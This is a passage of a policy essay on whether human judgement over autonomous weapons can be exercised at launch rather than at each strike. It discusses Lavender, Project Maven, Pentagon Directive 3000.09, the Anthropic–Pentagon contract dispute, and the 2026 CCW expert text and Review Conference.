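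Two experiments with specialists found more caution. Shany and Shereshevsky report that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when human analysts had (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg 2022). In Whyte (2023), elite decision-makers in cyber conflicts relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was the only source. These results make it hard to claim that people always defer to machines. But deciding whether to start a military action is very different from approving the fortieth target of a shift, and the research on divided attention predicts problems with the second task.

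### Cases of rapid approval

In 2003 American Patriot batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The aircraft they hit included the American fighter mentioned earlier. A supervising human did not prevent either accident, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute both to simultaneous failures by people and machines. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the established practice was to default to its automated settings.

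There is less evidence about Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-sorting software, which has since become a system for nominating targets. A 2024 Bloomberg article, quoted in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reported that people using it could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances. Schwarz and Renic regard this as proof that approval has become mechanical. The pace is worrying, but the rate alone doesn't establish how many of the targets were wrong, or how much work other analysts had done on them before they reached the person signing.

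The best-known allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

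The army has acknowledged that the database exists, but the 20-second checks remain an allegation by anonymous insiders. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn against attributing the very high number of civilian deaths in Gaza to AI tools alone. Anger, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of fighters among civilians may all have contributed.

If the officers' account is accurate, it is also awkward for Shany and Shereshevsky's theory. They require only a formal ability to say no, and they say that a soldier who defers to a machine has still chosen to defer. By that standard, an officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds makes the required human choice, while a commander who spends a whole morning planning the noon launch does not. They leave the accuracy of such systems to others, but an ability to refuse does very little to protect the person on the list if nobody has time to use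 it.

### A careful launch against a hurried approval

To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose the weapon identifies 100 vehicles as tanks, but ten of them are civilian. An operator who properly examines a case catches eight mistakes in ten. A commander who thinks carefully before launch can choose a stricter setting that halves the mistakes, though the weapon will then miss some real tanks.

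| Arrangement | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary setting, nobody approves strikes | 10 |
| Ordinary setting, operator examines one case in ten and accepts the rest | 9.2 |
| Stricter setting, nobody approves strikes | 5 |
| Ordinary setting, operator examines every case | 2 |
| Stricter setting, operator examines every case | 1 |

On these numbers, the careful launch is much better than the hurried approval, which prevents fewer than one mistake in ten. An army that boasted of having a human in the loop while its operators approved nine in ten targets without looking at them would deserve Heller's criticism. Its commander would have exercised more judgement by choosing the stricter setting and removing the operator.

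But Heller's evidence is about people who are tired, rushed or overloaded. It does not show that an operator with enough time and a clear picture would add nothing, and in the table that operator prevents more mistakes than the stricter setting does. Bad late decisions are a reason to improve the conditions for making them, or to launch fewer weapons at once so that operators can keep up. They support relying on an early decision alone only where an army can do neither, for instance because the enemy is jamming the link, and even there the army could choose not to launch.

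The table also covers only mistakes about what the vehicle is. The tank beside the stream really is a tank, so neither a stricter setting nor a better classifier would help its crew. An operator could help the crew, even with only a minute to spare, if the army had asked the operator to look for people near the vehicle and allowed a delay.

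## Where official rules place human judgement

An army may have an operator watch a screen for the crew at the stream. The official texts that bear most directly on whether it must are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the conclusions that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026. Neither requires a person to approve each strike, but they differ on how much a commander must decide before launch.

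### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but it does not define "appropriate". The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the setting, and can differ between two functions of one weapon. It added that people can exercise this judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. The commander of the tank-hunting weapon exercises judgement in this way at noon.

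The key phrase also concerns design. A weapon complies if it allows people to exercise the appropriate level of judgement, and the directive does not specify when they do so. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. That clause applies to the launch, but it does not require anyone to review the decision afterwards. American policy therefore allowed for a version of the earlier-phase claim in November 2012, some months before Schmitt and Thurnher published theirs.

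The 2023 edition kept the phrase but changed some of the rules around it. The 2012 edition required a weapon to complete its engagements within a period consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The 2023 edition extended this requirement to the geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. If the commander had intended the tank hunt only for clear air, a weapon that met dust at two o'clock would now have to stop or get further input. This is an improvement for anyone who relies on the judgement at noon, because it ties the weapon to the conditions under which the commander made that judgement. It works only for conditions that somebody thought to specify and that the weapon can detect.

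Both editions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require senior officials to review most such weapons twice, before development and before fielding, and to check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement. Both exempt from the reviews supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attack. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

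Under the directive's rule on jamming, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its communications link must not select targets that an operator has not already chosen. The directive has no equivalent rule for autonomous weapons.

The update the White House ordered in 2026 could keep the famous phrase but change its effect, for instance by exempting more weapons from the senior review.

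### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

The same ambiguity came up in a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI models of the American company Anthropic for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, including one for weapons with no human in the loop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be important for national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. This argument depends on how well the models perform, so it would no longer apply if they became reliable enough.

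The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement either, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful uses to allow. Both sides could say they wanted a human involved and mean different things by it. A commander who launches the tank-hunting weapon at noon is involved in its strike at three, and the directive permits such a launch once the weapon has passed its reviews. A promise to follow law and policy would therefore not have given Anthropic the exception it asked for.

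### The Geneva text and its versions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, has protocols that restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Its chair was Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador whose government favours the "wider loop". UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists drafts of 18 December 2025 and of 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September.

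The text is not binding. It was drafted under a mandate to formulate elements "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether the eventual agreement would be a treaty. It is still the closest thing to a common position on when humans must exercise judgement, since the United States, Russia and China all let it pass.

The paragraph numbers changed several times, so the same rule has different names in different commentaries:

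| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as such a weapon | I.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | III.2 | 32 | 32 |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | III.4 | 34 | Deleted |
| Need for human judgement and control | III.6 | 36 | 35 in the draft of 3 September |
| Measures to secure it | III.7A–E | 36(a)–(d) | 36 at adoption |

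### Which weapons the text covers

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, covers a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It includes systems for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target, so a commander who gives the weapon a description of a tank does not make it less autonomous. A defender of the earlier-phase claim can accept this, because the claim is about whether people made the required judgements, not what the weapon is called.

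By September the dispute had moved to an exemption. A new second sentence in paragraph 25(a) excluded systems that people send against a specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the exemption does not apply.

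This is almost the line the Pentagon draws between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

The chair also said that whether a system belongs to the category depends on what it can do, whatever its main purpose. On that reading, a drone that could find and attack targets on its own belongs to the category even if an operator always approves the strike.

Several states thought the exemption was too broad. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of an earlier sitting that week, Bangladesh asked for "a group of specific targets" instead. Its delegate explained that the change of word order matters because a system might pick individual targets out of a specific group, whereas in a group of specific targets a human has determined each one. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets," he said. Panama, Colombia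 and the Red Cross preferred the same wording, and New Zealand thought it could be a helpful clarification.

Ireland's delegate objected that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Ireland, Panama and New Zealand were among those who welcomed Brazil's proposal to tie the exemption to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Their concern applies to the drone swarm that arrives after the tanks it was sent to attack have scattered.

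The chair kept the words "specific group of targets" instead of adopting Bangladesh's formula. But he gave Bangladesh part of what it wanted by explaining that naming a category is not enough to exempt a weapon. A weapon that is not exempt is still allowed if it meets the conditions in the rest of the text.

### Effects that people can anticipate and limit

The strictest of those conditions in the December draft bans the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. The ban applies to particular uses rather than to a model of weapon, so the tank-hunting weapon might be allowed in an empty desert but banned beside a quarry.

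The commander has to meet this requirement before launch, and meeting it means knowing the range of possible effects but not each target. That knowledge depends on good testing, so another part of the draft says states should test the weapons in realistic simulations and make sure commanders and operators understand the weapons' limitations.

The phrase "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict) weakens the ban, because states that think a careful launch satisfies existing law can read the ban the same way. The wording also leaves open whether each strike or the whole deployment counts as the attack whose effects the commander must anticipate.

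### Measures before launch and during use

The December draft then states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the weapons' use and effects within the law. Five measures follow, mostly things that people do or build in before launch:

| Measure | Before launch | During use |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | Possible | Possible, but the draft sets no time |
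| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | People set them | The weapon keeps within them |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Designers build in the restriction | A human must intervene to allow a change |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Designers build in the mechanism | A person may be able to switch the weapon off |
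| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | People set both | The weapon keeps within them |

The first measure comes closest to what critics want. It calls for a human assessment of the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. If this means the effects of the strike at three o'clock, a human might have to assess that strike. But the wording also allows a commander to assess at noon what the weapon's selecting and engaging are likely to do. To satisfy Lieblich and Benvenisti, the measure would have to require a human to assess each target as the weapon finds it.

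Limiting the number of engagements makes the commander think about the whole mission, which Schmitt and Thurnher's limit per tank does not.

The measure on mission parameters is relevant to Davidovic's language-model agents, which revise their plans as they go. An agent told to stop the enemy's armour would not be allowed to switch from tanks to fuel lorries by itself if the change counted as significant. It could perhaps reorder its smaller goals, but the draft gives no test for distinguishing that from a significant change.

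Deactivation is the only measure that would let a person respond to new events during the mission, but the rule is loosely worded. Under this wording, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A weapon with a timer that ends its mission at four o'clock would comply through the second option, even if nobody could stop it when the front collapsed at two.

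The December text is compatible with the claim that people can make the required judgement earlier, but it sets conditions on what that judgement must cover. The commander at noon might meet these conditions, but a commander who sends the weapon over a whole province for a week, with no cap on strikes, would not. Another provision places the legal obligations on states, parties and individuals, "not on machines", which rules out the excuse that the weapon decided. It does not settle Sari's question of whether a machine may carry out the verification for which people remain responsible.

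### What changed before adoption

States weakened the text in the last months. The July draft no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair told the September session that he had removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because states could not agree whether to use "shall", which sounded like a treaty, or "should", which might have weakened existing duties. He also split one of the measures on human control in two, so that its opening point stood alone, and added an explanation to a disputed paragraph on predictability. Switzerland called the result the minimum basis for moving forward.

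The central phrase also seems to have changed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair spoke of "control and human judgment", in that order, when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week. Türkiye's delegate had used the same order on the night of the adoption. If "human" now qualifies only "judgment", states that dislike "human control" as a legal term have less to object to.

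In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that human control was a new term, that the law of armed conflict did not require it, and that states understood it differently. It opposed combining judgement and control in a single standard and wanted the CCW group to spell out existing legal duties and practical measures instead. The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but the United States' own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague.

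Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 drone is made, gave the adopted text its most permissive reading. Its delegate told the meeting that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the paragraph on mission parameters allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a human has authorised beforehand. This amounts to the claim that human judgement only moves to an earlier phase. Türkiye's reading does not bind other states, but nothing in the December measures clearly contradicts it.

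Russia, too, calls human control important for obeying the law, and wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the table at the last minute. All of them joined the consensus on the same report. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on an international law blog, is *Consensus Without Agreement?*

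### The Red Cross wants narrower targets

In its August comments to the group, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports the July draft as a basis for a treaty. It urges states to keep the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate, the measures on human control, and the requirements of predictability and reliability. It also asks for two additions.

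One proposed rule would forbid weapons that people or their presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would acquire them.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and this can change. In the ICRC's example, an army uses a civilian bus to carry troops and then returns it to civilian service before the strike. (The December draft had spoken of "military objects", which is a looser term.)

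This proposal keeps the judgement early but makes it safer. A tank identified as a target at noon will still be a tank at three, whereas a bus in military use at noon may have returned to civilian use by then. The proposal therefore removes one of the main reasons for a second check. It would probably help those who defend the noon launch in open country, while ruling out many of the launches that worry critics most.

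Even with both additions, some reasons for a second look would remain. The weapon could still fire at the tank beside the stream, because its profile represents a vehicle and not the three men washing next to it. Neither addition would help a crew surrendering from inside the tank, and only the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions would protect the farmer sheltering behind it.

Campaigners want more than this text offers but are willing to build on it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 on whose behalf Brazil spoke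 a year earlier.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was responsible for the decision on negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on a binding protocol. In September, four of them had also pressed for the exemption in paragraph 25 to take account of when and where the attack happens. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

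The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The outcome had been in doubt since September, when Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported the two countries' resistance on the day the experts' talks ended. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law already covers the weapons.

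Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

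The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. This goes slightly beyond their previous task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, but granted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the experts had no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

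States put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They did not settle whether it will prohibit anything, including weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban. They also did not choose between Türkiye's reading and Bangladesh's, so the experts will have to discuss again whether it is enough for a commander to name a category of targets.
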